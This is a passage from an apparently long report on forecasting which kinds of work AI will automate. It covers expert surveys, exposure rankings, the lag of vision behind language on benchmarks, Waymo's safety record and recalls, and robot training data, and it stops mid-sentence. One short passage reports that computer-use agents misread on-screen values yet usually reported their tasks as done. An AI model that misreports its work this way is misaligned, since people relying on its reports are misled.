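The researchers therefore had a good sense of how many milestones would be reached, but their views on which would come first added almost nothing to the forecast. This assessment is a little unfair to them, because nobody could have known the total in advance, and Levermore rounded their probabilities down, which made their score somewhat worse.

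### Later surveys

Researchers were slow to change their minds about the order in which tasks would be automated. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) reports a 2019 survey in which the median respondent gave speech transcription a 70% chance of reaching human level within ten years. The median was 58% for LEGO assembly and 55% for folding laundry, both slightly higher than the 50% for translation. Only 16 to 22 people answered each question.

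Forecasts still went wrong after chatbots arrived. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) surveyed 2,778 researchers in late 2023, after the release of GPT-4. The researchers expected AI to be able to install the electrical wiring in a new home in 17 years, prove theorems worthy of a top journal in 22, and solve a long-standing mathematical problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, in 27. Three years later, AI had helped to solve two Millennium problems, by Pagel's count, but wiring a house still required an electrician.

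Strictly, the milestone rules out human help after the initial instructions, but Torres reports that experts guided Claude for months towards its proof of the Riemann hypothesis. This may reduce the forecast's error by a few years, but not by twenty.

The 2023 survey also asked respondents to name an occupation that would be among the last to become fully automatable. They named computer and mathematical jobs more often than any other job family. These jobs rank at or near the top on exposure scores. People in computing may know more about what is hard in their own work than in an electrician's.

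Forecasts of AI progress in mathematics and programming have repeatedly been too low. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes a 2025 survey in which a quarter of experts gave AI about an 81% chance of solving a Millennium Prize problem by 2040, and another quarter gave it only 30%. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the median expert expected AI to score 33% on a set of hard programming problems by the end of 2030. GPT-5.2 scored 33% on one quarter's problems soon after the survey closed, so progress expected to take five years had taken a few months, though later sets may be harder.

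Forecasts for truck driving, by contrast, moved later. In 2016 the researchers expected AI to outperform truck drivers by 2027. In the 2022 round, run by Stein-Perlman and colleagues, the median forecast was ten years away, in 2032. The two rounds averaged the answers slightly differently, but a five-year delay over six years suggests that progress on driving had been slower than researchers expected.

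### How the question changes the answer

Some of the error in surveys comes from how their questions are worded. In 2023, Grace and colleagues asked one group when machines would be better and cheaper than people at every task, and another group when machines would be better and cheaper in every occupation. Respondents gave a 50% chance of this happening by 2047 for tasks and by 2116 for occupations. If an occupation is just a bundle of tasks, the two dates should be about the same.

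Grace and colleagues can't explain the gap. Respondents may have pictured physical work only when thinking about occupations, or they may have considered adoption even though the question told them not to. AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) had also told respondents to "Think feasibility, not adoption." If either explanation is right, researchers asked about tasks forget the parts of the job that exposure scores also leave out.

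Smaller changes in wording also affect forecasts. In 2023, some respondents gave the year in which AI would have a 50% chance of beating people at every task, and their answers put it 17 years away. Others gave the probability that this would happen by fixed years, and their answers implied a 50% chance in 34 years.

A vague question can make a forecast impossible to score. *Forecasting Transformative AI* (Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee, 2019) surveyed people at three AI conferences in 2018. The median answers were that AI could already do 21.5% of the tasks people are paid for, and would be able to do 40% in five years and 60% in ten. The five-year forecast came due in 2023, but it can't be checked because nobody had listed the tasks. The 2023 exposure ratings don't settle it either, because they measure whether AI halves the time a worker needs for a task, not whether it can do the task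 alone.

The same survey included a few questions about events in the next three years, such as when self-driving cars would be available. Of the 157 experts, 41 gave at least one of these events a chance of exactly 0% or 100%, even though the field had surprised its own researchers several times in the previous decade.

### The rankings that changed places

Gao and Huang (2026), in *The atomic structure of work*, compared Frey and Osborne's ranking with those of the language-model era. They had language models split 1,961 O\*NET work activities into 15,817 small steps, such as locating a leak or cutting a pipe, and grouped the steps by how similar their descriptions were. Then they averaged several sets of scores within each group. The groups at the two extremes changed places:

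| Kind of work | Frey and Osborne, 2013 | Eloundou and colleagues, 2023 | New index, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical work with tools | 0.70 | 0.09 | 0.06 |
| Monitoring equipment | 0.65 | 0.21 | 0.04 |
| Data analysis | 0.34 | 0.54 | 0.60 |
| Planning and design | 0.29 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

Someone who used the 2013 ranking to choose a career would have favoured planning over work with tools, but planning is now more exposed to automation.

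Overall, though, the 2013 scores and the 2026 index are close to unrelated rather than reversed, with a correlation of only −0.12 across nearly 2,000 individual activities. Telemarketers were near the top in 2013 and led the language-model ranking ten years later. Hand sewers were also near the top in 2013, but language models can't sew.

Part of the reversal comes from how automation was defined. Frey and Osborne counted robots as automation, while the 2023 ratings gave physical work a zero by design. Gao and Huang acknowledge this but argue that definitions don't explain all of it, because the score that Felten and colleagues published in 2021 already has the newer order and involved no language model. This reply is weak because none of the ten applications in that score moves an object, so it leaves out robots just as the 2023 ratings do.

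A stronger objection to treating the reversal as a change over time is that researchers can produce it within a single year. The robotics score that Sartor and colleagues published in 2026 ranks job families in almost exactly the opposite order to the language-model score. A forecaster who included robots in 2026 would therefore still rank manual work near the top, much as Frey and Osborne did.

Gao and Huang rule out one other explanation, that the jobs themselves had changed. When they repeated the comparison using O\*NET's 2014 descriptions of each occupation, the extremes still swapped places.

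They sum up their view in a formula for the exposure of occupation $j$ at time $t$:

$$S_j(t) = \sum_k \omega_{kj}\,\Psi_k(t)\,\Gamma_k(t)$$

Here $\omega_{kj}$ is the share of the job that uses ability $k$, such as language or handling objects, $\Psi_k$ is how good AI is at it, and $\Gamma_k$ is how willing institutions are to let AI do it. Because $\Psi_k$ and $\Gamma_k$ appear only as a product, a change in exposure can't show which of them changed. If AI became twice as good at handling objects and institutions became half as willing to let it do so, exposure would stay the same.

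### Errors about skills and errors about adoption

The older forecasts look quite different when each is scored once for the skill and once for the job:

| Forecast | When AI would gain the skill | When jobs would change |
|---|---|---|
| Levy and Murnane on driving, 2004 | Too late | Right for about two decades |
| Frey and Osborne, 2013 | Too early for manual work, too late for creative work | Much too early, if read as job losses |
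| Hinton on radiology, 2016 | Roughly right for some images | Much too early |
| Survey of AI researchers, 2016 | Too early for laundry, decades too late for mathematics | Not asked |

Forecasts of which skills machines would acquire have been both too optimistic and too pessimistic, and the type of skill doesn't fully predict which. Researchers in 2016 were too optimistic about robots, but Levy and Murnane had been too pessimistic about driving, which is also a physical skill. Both groups judged what would be hard by the methods of their own time. For Levy and Murnane, those methods were written rules. For the 2016 researchers, they were systems that had just learned to win at Go and could barely hold a conversation.

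The errors about jobs look more consistent, since change came more slowly than Frey and Osborne's readers or Hinton expected. But adoption can also be faster than expected, so adding a few years to every forecast wouldn't be a reliable correction. The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports that participants' forecasts for 2025 were about right on benchmark scores but too low on the growth of AI companies' revenue. Revenue isn't the same as automated jobs, but customers did buy AI faster than these forecasters expected.

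Errors about when AI will learn a skill and how long firms will take to adopt it can also cancel out. Suppose a forecaster expects AI to learn a skill in 2030 and firms to take two years to adopt it, but AI learns it in 2026 and firms take six years. The forecast of 2032 is right, although both parts are off by four years. Levy and Murnane's view of driving jobs held up in roughly this way, and someone who trusted their reasoning because drivers still had jobs would have been unprepared for driverless taxis.

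## How fast visual perception is catching up with language

Forecasters have often been wrong about which skills AI would gain first. There are now enough dated test results to measure how many years AI's vision lags behind its language ability. Knowing this lag would help forecast when a job that needs both skills, such as building inspection, could be automated. If AI matched people at reading building codes in 2024 and vision ran three years behind language, 2027 would be a reasonable first guess for when it will match them at spotting cracks in photographs of joists.

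### Measuring catch-up time

To measure catch-up time, take a text test and a comparable visual one, and find the date when the best AI system first matched people on each:

$$C = T_{\text{visual}} - T_{\text{text}}$$

Suppose that in March 2024 AI matched clerks at copying totals from typed invoices, and that in September 2025 it matched them at copying totals from photographs of the same invoices. The catch-up time for this task would be 18 months.

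In a fair pair like this, the tests differ only in whether the model needs to see. Real pairs usually differ in other ways. The human level may come from experts on one test and passers-by on the other, or only one test may give partial credit or let the model write code. The software that connects a model to a test can also change the result. Digital Matters' *GPT-6 Astra Scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with neutral software and 99.9% with OpenAI's own on ARC-AGI-3, a test of finding one's way in unfamiliar environments. If a visual test used neutral software and its text partner used the developer's, the pair could show a large gap even for a model that saw perfectly.

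### Two-minute tasks at a computer

METR, an organisation that tests leading AI systems, measures progress by a model's 50% time horizon, which is how long people take to do tasks that the model completes half the time. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) estimated horizons from nine existing benchmarks. In software, mathematics contests and science questions, the best models had horizons of roughly 50 to 200 minutes, which were doubling every two to six months. In computer use, where an AI agent uses ordinary programs and websites, horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter but growing at a similar rate.

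If two skills grow equally fast, a ratio between their horizons translates into a delay. With a ratio $R$ and a doubling time $D$, the delay is

$$C = D \log_2 R.$$

A ratio of 50 is about 5.6 doublings, so with a doubling time of four months the lag is about 23 months. This fits METR's estimate that computer use was about two years behind. Doubling times of two and six months would give lags of 11 and 34 months. If both skills grow at the same rate, computer use would never catch up and would reach every level about two years late.

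Later results on OSWorld, a benchmark of short computer tasks that agents do from screenshots, allow a rough check with real dates. According to *Where's my ten minute AGI?*, people take a median of 112 seconds and succeed about 73% of the time, while the best AI systems of 2025 managed a little over 40%. Greverse lists scores of 14.9% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet in October 2024, 28.0% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025 and 72.5% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 in February 2026. AI therefore passed 50% in 2025 or very early 2026, and was level with people by February 2026.

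For text, the AI time horizon on METR's software tasks was about 100 minutes in spring 2025. It had doubled every seven months since 2019, and possibly every four months from 2024. At those rates, it would have passed two minutes around the end of 2022, so the catch-up time at the 50% level is between about two and three years.

Comparing this pair doesn't isolate the effect of vision, though. METR also looked at WebArena, a benchmark in which agents can read a web page's underlying text instead of looking at the page, and found these agents about as far behind as those that used screenshots. Much of the delay may therefore have come from operating a computer rather than from seeing the screen. OSWorld was also the only benchmark of its kind in the comparison, and METR warned that its estimate was very uncertain. But in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR still expects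 horizons for different kinds of valuable work to differ by several orders of magnitude.

Testing both abilities on the same tasks gives a better comparison. In Artificial Analysis' *Browser-based office work for AI agents is solved* (2026), agents did the same 52 tasks in Excel, Word and PowerPoint both from screenshots, using clicks and keystrokes, and with code tools. The best models scored 98% from screenshots and two to three points more with code, at a half to a third of the cost. That difference in scores is a good estimate of how much accuracy agents still lose by working through a screen. The results show the size of the gap in December 2026 but not how long it took to narrow.

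Most of the points agents still lost came from misreading values on the screen, and the agents usually reported the work as done anyway. These unreported errors would matter more than the 98% to a firm that wanted to use the results without checking them.

### When the work takes hours

Scores on the original OSWorld kept rising after AI matched human performance. In August 2026, Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026) listed Claude Fable 5 at 86.0% and the best agent system at 90.2% on the verified version of the test. The 86.0% is the better measure of vision because its category excludes systems that also receive a text description of the screen or can act through code.

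These are still mostly two-minute tasks. *OSWorld 2.0* (XLANG Lab and collaborators, 2026) introduced 108 workflows that take a skilled person a median of about 1.6 hours. In one, the agent files an expense claim using receipts, emails and bank records, and has to react to a message that arrives halfway through. Claude Opus 4.8 had scored 83.5% on the older test but completed only 20.6% of the new tasks. A task counts as completed only if the agent passes every check, and there are about 27 checks per task, according to Epoch AI's *OSWorld 2.0*. With partial credit, the same model scored 54.8%.

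The reasons for failure had also changed. According to METR, the original test's creators found that 75% of failures came from inaccurate mouse clicks. On the longer tasks, XLANG Lab found that agents handled the screen well but forgot constraints, missed new information, guessed when they should have asked, and didn't check their work. Although clicking was the bottleneck in 2024, learning to click accurately wasn't enough for AI to do whole afternoons of office work.

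Clicking isn't entirely solved either. *OSWorld-Pro* (Dong, 2026) scored agents on more than 2,800 intermediate goals within about 300 tasks. Claude Opus 5 reached 75.7%, compared with 83.4% on OSWorld, and click mistakes were still among the common failures.

By late 2026 agents were finishing more of the long tasks, but it is easy to misjudge how many:

| Model | Tasks completed in full | With partial credit |
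|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 20.6% | 54.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 31.4% | 68.3% |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 32.0% | 66.9% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 41.7% | 77.9% |
| GPT-6 Astra | not given | 72.6% |

The figures for Opus 5 and Meta's Muse Spark are from Steel.dev's *OSWorld 2*. Those for Fable 5.1 are Anthropic's, as reported by Vellum. The last row is from OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, and covers only the tasks that work offline. OpenAI notes that Anthropic had modified the tasks and the grading for Fable 5.1, so the last two rows don't show which model is better. But the agents clearly improved within a few months, and the best of them still left more than half of the tasks at least partly unfinished.

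### The ceiling and the floor

Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, tested 18 models on questions that are easy for people. In one, the model sees a picture of coffee mugs and has to count those at the front with no steam rising from them. The researchers, from Google, started with questions that at least one model had got wrong, and wrote variants of each by changing names, layout or other surface details. They dropped any family (a question and its variants) for which fewer than three in four people had answered the original question correctly. After further checks, 544 questions remained, in 136 families of four.

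On a single try, the five best models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly. To see how dependable the models were, Kelly and colleagues gave each model every question six times. They distinguish a model's ceiling, meaning what it gets right at least once in several attempts, from its floor, meaning what it gets right every time. If a model answers correctly $c$ times out of six, the ceiling and floor for four attempts are

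$$\text{ceiling} = 1 - \frac{\binom{6-c}{4}}{\binom{6}{4}}, \qquad \text{floor} = \frac{\binom{c}{4}}{\binom{6}{4}}.$$

A model that is right five times out of six has a single-try score of 83%, a ceiling of 100% and a floor of 5/15, or 33%. For a family of four questions, the floor is the product of the four questions' floors, so it is the chance of 16 correct answers in a row. On this measure, the average of the five best models fell to 86%, although each had a ceiling of 100%.

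AI can often speed up a worker if its best answers are good, because the worker can throw away the bad ones. Full automation removes the person who would have noticed them. If an inspector's software judges 200 joists a day and is right about 98% of them, it will make about four mistakes a day, and the chance of a day without any is $0.98^{200}$, or under 2%. If nobody knows which joists it got wrong, someone has to check all 200. Mistakes matter much less in other work, such as sorting holiday photographs, so how reliable the AI must be depends on how much harm an error does.

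Firms can run a model several times and take the most common answer, but this raises the floor only if the model's mistakes vary between runs. Across the 18 models, about half of the shortfall came from questions that a model got wrong all six times. GPT-6.2 Astra, the best model, had a ceiling of 97.9% and a floor of 97.5% on individual questions, so almost all of its mistakes were of this kind. A second model may not catch them either, since different models tended to fail on the same questions. In one family of questions, 15 of the 18 models failed on the same variant.

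It is less clear that people have a higher floor. Kelly and colleagues had people answer each original question once, and 90.8% of the answers to the questions the researchers kept were correct. Twelve of the models scored higher on a single try. If a person had a 90.8% chance of getting each question right and the answers were independent, they would get 16 in a row right only 21% of the time. People's mistakes probably cluster on certain questions, which would raise their floor above 21%, but the researchers acknowledge that they didn't measure it.

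### Where the remaining mistakes are

About 73% of the models' wrong answers came from errors in visual perception, mainly misjudging positions and directions or miscounting objects. An AI model assigned the causes, and a second one put the share at 72%. The figure is a little less striking given that 58% of the questions included an image. Comparing the models with people gives stronger evidence that vision lags. People were most accurate on the vision questions and least accurate on mathematics and reasoning, while the models did best on mathematics and worst on vision.

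This is close to the test of Moravec's paradox that Narayanan said nobody had done. Across 19 types of question, human and model accuracy had a rank correlation of −0.64. But the researchers had looked for easy questions that models fail, so the result could partly reflect the selection Narayanan objected to.

When Kelly and colleagues reduced the reasoning effort of Google's Gemini 4 Carbon from high to low, its floor on mathematical questions fell from 97.5% to 55.1%, but its floor on vision questions fell only from 69.9% to 66.8%. A firm therefore can't improve a model's weak vision much by paying for more reasoning.

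Newer models helped much more. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 is dated 1 September, and Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) followed ten weeks later. Together with two OpenAI models, they provide a second pair for measuring catch-up time:

| Model | Date in 2026 | Floor, reasoning and language | Floor, vision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | September | 81.5% | 30.5% |
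| Claude Fable 5.2 | November | 83.3% | 62.4% |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | 88.9% | 73.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | By November | 88.9% | 90.2% |

The vision and language tests use the same format, grading and models, so comparing them is much fairer than comparing OSWorld with software. Nobody measured the human floor, so the level to reach here is GPT-6 Astra's 88.9% in language. OpenAI's models reached it in vision about two months later. After ten weeks, Anthropic's models had not yet reached Fable 5.1's language level in vision.

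Two months is probably too short an estimate of how long vision took to catch up with language, because an earlier OpenAI model may already have reached 88.9% in language. The language score also rests on only 18 families of questions, and its margin of error runs from 72% to 100%. The safest conclusion is that vision was improving much faster than language in late 2026 and that the best model had little or no gap left between the two on this test.

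Other visual tests are much harder. In *HumanSightBench* (2026), which covers 21 basic visual abilities, the best accuracy was 27.5% at counting and 45.3% at recognising text. GPT-6 Astra came first or tied for first in 14 abilities but was behind Alibaba's Qwen-3.8-Max at perceiving colour. "Vision" therefore covers many skills with different catch-up times, and forecasting when the inspector's job could be automated would require a test of finding defects. Most of the pictures in *Humanity's First Exam* are AI-generated, and somebody has already chosen what each one shows, whereas an inspector has to know where to look.

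### Compared with research mathematics

AI improved even faster in mathematics. Tier 4 of FrontierMath consists of research-level problems that take specialists hours or days. In July 2025 the best model solved 6.3% of them (Wolf, 2025, *FrontierMath benchmark shows AI struggling with advanced mathematics*). GPT-5 Pro later reached 13% (Epoch AI, *FrontierMath Tier 4*), and GPT-5.4 Pro reached 38% (Epoch AI, *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*). GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% in September 2026. By the end of that month, GPT-6.1 Sol had scored 100% (LLM Reference, *FrontierMath Tier 4*).

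Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* explains that a June 2026 revision of the test corrected 12 problems and removed another 7, so some correct answers may have counted as wrong in 2025. These errors can't explain most of the rise. The 6.3% score corresponds to 3 problems out of 48, and even if the model had also solved all 19 faulty ones, it would have scored only 46%.

OSWorld scores rose from 28% to 86% in 18 months, while Tier 4 scores rose from 6% to nearly 98% in 14 months. This fits the idea that AI was improving faster at mathematics than at visual computer work, but percentage gains on the two benchmarks aren't directly comparable. Tier 4 also has no obvious human level, since each problem requires a specialist in its branch of mathematics.

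The popular contrast between AI's success at research mathematics and its failure to count mugs is an unfair measure of catch-up time. On FrontierMath, models can run code and use up to a million tokens, and one correct answer is enough. On *Humanity's First Exam*, they have no tools, and the 86% score counts only unbroken runs of 16 correct answers. On a single try, GPT-6 Astra scored 96.8% on these easy questions, almost the same as its 97.6% on FrontierMath's Tier 4. AI's profile is odd because the two scores are so close, even though nearly everyone can answer the easy questions and hardly anyone can do the mathematics.

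### In bursts or across the board

A forecaster also needs to know whether AI tends to improve at everything together or at one kind of task at a time. In *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) call the first pattern a rising tide and the second a crashing wave. The researchers, at MIT FutureTech, had experienced workers rate the output of 41 language models on more than 6,000 O\*NET tasks, including the legal work discussed earlier, and collected over 60,000 ratings. An output counted as a success if a manager could use it without edits.

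They modelled the chance of success as depending on $T$, the time the task takes a person:

$$\Pr(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\alpha + \beta \log_{10} T)}}$$

The slope $\beta$ distinguishes the two patterns. If it is steep, AI succeeds at nearly all short tasks and fails at nearly all long ones, so each improvement suddenly lets it do a new group of tasks. If it is shallow, each improvement raises the success rate a little on all tasks. Mertens and colleagues estimated a slope of −0.27, compared with −1.08 in METR's data on software and research tasks. If the success rate on a task is 60%, making the task ten times longer lowers the rate to 53% with the shallow slope and 34% with the steep one.

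In nearly all kinds of work, AI appeared to improve gradually across many tasks at once. On tasks that take people an hour and a half, the best models' success rate rose from about 60% in the second quarter of 2024 to more than 70% in the third quarter of 2025. If the trend continues, models will succeed at 88% to 97% of the tasks by 2030. Mertens and colleagues think this gives governments several years to prepare.

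The study measured AI progress only on text tasks. The researchers used GPT-4 to select tasks on which a language model could save at least 10% of the time, left out purely physical work, and put all the necessary information into the prompt. Workers accepted more of the answers in installation, maintenance and repair than in legal work, but the sample could include a mechanic's written estimate and not the engine repair itself, so this doesn't mean AI is closer to replacing mechanics than lawyers. Models also didn't have to open files or navigate a program, so the study can't show whether vision improves along with language.

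*Humanity's First Exam* suggests that AI abilities don't always improve gradually. Between Fable 5.1 and Fable 5.2, the floor in vision doubled while the floor in language hardly moved. But part of that jump comes from the strict scoring, which requires 16 correct answers in a row. If every attempt has the same independent chance of success, raising that chance by four points, from 93% to 97%, nearly doubles the chance of 16 correct answers in a row, from 31% to 61%.

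The same arithmetic applies to an employer that can't tolerate mistakes. AI could get steadily better at judging photographs of joists for years while the city still paid someone to check every one, and then become reliable enough to work unchecked within one or two model releases. Mertens and colleagues expect several years of warning for text-based work, but there might not be that much warning for this kind of task, even if AI improved as smoothly at vision as at writing.

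## How fast driving and robot handling are catching up

An AI system that judges photographs reliably still can't find its way around a building site, because that takes grounded perception, the ability to understand a real scene well enough to act in it. Driving has the longest public record of any grounded skill, so it offers the best evidence of how long such a skill takes to go from demonstration to paid work. Robots that handle objects are at a much earlier stage.

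### From the desert to half a million rides a week

In March 2004 DARPA, the US military's research agency, offered $1 million to the first team whose vehicle could drive itself across 142 miles of desert within ten hours. Fifteen vehicles started, and the best one drove 7.5 miles. Eighteen months later, according to DARPA (2014), five vehicles finished a 132-mile course. In 2007 the agency moved the contest to a mock city, where vehicles had to merge, park and cross junctions among other traffic, and six of the 11 teams finished.

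Anyone who had watched vehicles go from 5% of a desert course to all of it in 18 months might have expected driverless taxis by 2010. They took another decade:

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 2007 | Six vehicles finish a mock city course with traffic |
| 2009 | Google starts its self-driving car project |
| 2015 | A blind man rides alone on public roads in Austin |
| 2017 | Members of the public join a trial in Phoenix |
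| 2020 | Driverless taxis open to the public in Phoenix |
| May 2024 | 50,000 paid rides a week |
| Spring 2026 | 500,000 paid rides a week |

One company, which became Waymo in 2016, took the steps from 2009 on. The 2020 date is from *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), a study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), and the ride counts are from Oh's *Waymo’s now serving more than 500,000 paid robotaxi rides every week*.

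Waymo's rides grew tenfold in under two years, doubling about every seven months. At that pace, the company would have reached a million rides a week by the end of 2026, as its co-chief executive Tekedra Mawakana predicted in Technology Magazine's *Waymo Targets One Million Weekly Autonomous Trips by 2026*. But in mid-November it was still reporting "more than half a million", according to *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026).

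Waymo's fleet grew by about half between February and November 2026, while weekly rides grew by only about a quarter, so a shortage of cars doesn't explain the slowdown. Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, calculates that 47.9% of the miles Waymo drove in California in the third quarter had no passenger, up from 41.1% in the second. Hubbard suggests that the fleet may have grown faster than demand, or that Waymo was moving cars into new territory.

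Driverless cars are also still rare. In the places and years that IIHS studied (2021 to 2024), people drove about 222 billion miles and Waymo's driverless cars drove about 50 million, or one mile for every 4,400 that people drove. Few companies have got as far as Waymo. The California State Assembly counts 36 companies with permits to test with a driver, down from 58, and only three that have ever received a permit to deploy without one. The thirteen years from the mock city to a public service may therefore be closer to the fastest possible time than to a typical one.

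### Safer on average

By its own analysis, Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by June 2026, with 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers. Its cars were in 0.67 such crashes per million miles, against 3.77 for people. The human figure comes from police records, which Waymo adjusted for the parts of each city where its cars drive. It also raised the figure because people fail to report about 32% of injury crashes. Without that increase the human rate would be

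$$3.77 \times (1 - 0.32) = 2.56$$

and the reduction would be 74%. The result is therefore not very sensitive to the correction.

IIHS independently reached a similar result, though it had to rely on the companies' crash reports and on mileage that Waymo volunteers. After removing duplicates and bumps too minor for a person to report, it found that Waymo's cars had 68% fewer crashes than people and 81% fewer injury crashes. They had 76% fewer crashes in Phoenix and 35% fewer in San Francisco, but 4% more in Austin, where the sample was relatively small.

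Neither study shows how the cars would perform everywhere. Waymo's human benchmark excludes freeways, and analysts cited by Quartz (2026) point out that the cars drive only on urban roads that Waymo has mapped in advance. Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at MIT, told Sataua that the software also keeps changing, so data from older miles may not reflect how the cars drive now. The age of the data matters less than it used to, because the fleet drove about 100 million of the 271 million miles in the first half of 2026.

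### What rare situations do to the date

Waymo began offering freeway rides to the public in California in November 2025. The following May, some of its cars drove past ramp-closure signs into construction zones, according to CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones*. Waymo stopped freeway rides, recalled the cars and updated their software. In late July, Barmann (2026) reported in *Waymos Set to Return to SF Freeways Following Mishaps, Recall* that the cars were about to return to freeways.

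The update didn't solve the problem. Between 1 October and 9 November, Waymo's cars had 11 more closed-lane incidents, according to Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*. On 6 November, another car tried to get around highway patrol vehicles deliberately holding back traffic. On 11 November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways until the company shows that it has fixed the problem (Associated Press, *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*, 2026). Waymo then stopped driverless freeway rides everywhere. It also issued two recalls covering 4,488 cars, one for closed freeway lanes and one for failing to stay stopped when police direct traffic by hand. At the end of November, one of the two problems still had no fix.

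Nobody was hurt in the construction zones, and the failures were rare. At half a million rides a week, Waymo gave about 2.9 million rides in those 40 days, or roughly 260,000 for each closed-lane incident. The rate per freeway ride must have been higher, since most rides probably stayed on city streets and Waymo offered freeway rides in only five of its 13 operating areas (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*). Still, a dozen mistakes halted a service that looked excellent on average. Waymo's cars share their software, so a mistake by one casts doubt on them all, whereas a taxi driver who ignores a closure doesn't stop other drivers from working.

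A simple model shows why rare situations can delay full automation for so long. Suppose there are many kinds of odd situation, that kind $i$ comes up $f_i$ times per mile, and that engineers fix each kind for good as soon as the fleet has met it once. (This is generous, as the closed lanes show.) After $N$ miles, the rate at which cars still meet something new is

$$u(N) = \sum_i f_i\, e^{-f_i N}.$$

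There are probably more kinds of very rare driving situation than of fairly rare ones, so the rate at which a self-driving car meets new kinds falls slowly. If all kinds were equally rare, that rate would soon drop to almost nothing. But if there are about three times as many kinds each time the frequency falls tenfold, the rate falls only with the square root of the miles driven. Cutting it to a tenth then takes a hundred times as many miles.

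For Waymo, that would mean going from about 270 million miles to 27 billion. This would take around 130 years at the recent pace of about 200 million miles a year, or about seven years if the yearly mileage doubled every year. These figures are only illustrative, but the date seems to depend at least as much on how fast the fleet grows as on how good the cars already are. Simulation can shorten the wait, but only for situations that someone has thought to simulate.

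A company doesn't have to wait until its software can handle every kind of situation, because it can avoid some of them. Waymo took its taxis off freeways and kept them on city streets. A company can also have people help the software. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) explains that remote staff don't drive the cars but answer their questions and give advice, which the software can reject. In February 2026, about 70 of these staff were on duty at any time for 3,000 cars, or about one for every 43.

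In California, Waymo's cars stopped for remote help about four times per 100 rides in the third quarter, or once every 200 miles. Hubbard notes the rate per mile was the same as in the second quarter. If Waymo were getting close to running without human help, the rate should be falling, although two quarters are too few to establish a trend.

Whether driving counts as automated in 2026 depends on the definition. On a standard industry scale, Waymo's cars are at Level 4, meaning they need no supervision under certain conditions. A Level 5 car would drive itself under all conditions, and IIHS says no such vehicle exists. But a taxi driver in Phoenix can lose work to a Level 4 car, so a forecaster who waits for Level 5 would notice the change in jobs much too late.

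### How robots learn to handle things

Most factory robots repeat movements that an engineer has programmed. Newer robots can use a robot foundation model, often a vision-language-action model. This kind of model takes camera images and an instruction, such as "put the mug in the sink", and outputs movements for the arm and gripper.

Training usually starts from a model that has already learned from text and pictures on the web, so it can recognise a mug. People then operate a robot by remote control while a computer records the camera images $o_t$ and the operator's commands $a_t$ at each moment $t$. Training adjusts the model's parameters $\theta$ to make the recorded commands as likely as possible:

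$$\max_\theta \; \sum_t \log p_\theta\left(a_t \mid o_t, \text{instruction}\right)$$

Language models learn to predict the next word in much the same way. The big difference is that they have far more examples to learn from. Text on the web is already an example of what a language model has to produce. But when people fold shirts, nobody records how they move each joint or how hard their fingers press.

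Suppose a language model trains on ten trillion words, which would take about a billion hours to read aloud. A company that paid 1,000 people to operate robots full-time would collect about two million hours of recordings a year, so it would need more than 500 years to record a billion. Hours of speech and hours of robot movement aren't really comparable, and a robot may need fewer of them because it starts with what it has learned from the web, but no plausible number of operators would close a gap this large.

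Recordings of skilled operators also don't show a robot how to recover from its own mistakes. If its grip slips, the mug ends up in a position that appears in none of the recordings. Robots therefore need to practise as well, so that they make mistakes and learn to correct them.

Developers fill the gap in training data from several sources, which *‘AI Brains’ Are Coming for Blue Collar Work* (Urwin, 2026) describes company by company. Skild AI, a Pittsburgh startup, trained its model on more than 100,000 different simulated robot bodies. The model can reportedly adapt to situations that were not in its training, such as a broken leg or a jammed wheel. Simulation is inexpensive and records every command perfectly, but cloth, food and friction are hard to simulate accurately.

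Skild AI also uses internet videos, which show an enormous variety of people handling things, but the model has to infer the forces involved and the commands a robot would need. Remote operation supplies both, but a person has to operate the robot for every hour of data. FieldAI, another startup, relies more on data from robots at work, including on construction sites, and the company Humanoid uses data from one robot to improve the rest of its fleet. Waymo learns from its cars in a similar way, but a robotics company first needs customers who will pay for robots that aren't very good yet.

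### Demonstrations and paid work

The public evidence about these robots is much weaker than the evidence about cars. Urwin reports that investors value Skild AI at more than $14 billion, that Physical Intelligence, which is building a vision-language-action model, has raised over $1 billion, and that Humanoid trained its robot to walk in two days. He doesn't report success rates, working speeds or time between failures for any of the companies' robots. The valuation and funding reflect what investors expect, and a robot that can walk may still be unable to pack a box.

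Sartor and colleagues write that humanoid robots have yet to show that they can contribute to meaningful handling work, but that this could improve substantially in a short time. Their robotics exposure score assumes that robots already have the relevant skills. Anthropic's index of physical work seems to show more impressive results, but it covers robots of every kind, and most of the successes it counts are in limited settings.

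In a staged demonstration, the developer chooses the room, the objects and which attempt to show. Somebody may also be controlling the robot from out of sight. In paid work the customer's boxes arrive crushed or upside down, and the robot has to cope with them all day. Suppose a packing robot handles an item every 20 seconds, or 1,440 in an eight-hour shift, and a worker needs two minutes to sort out each failure:

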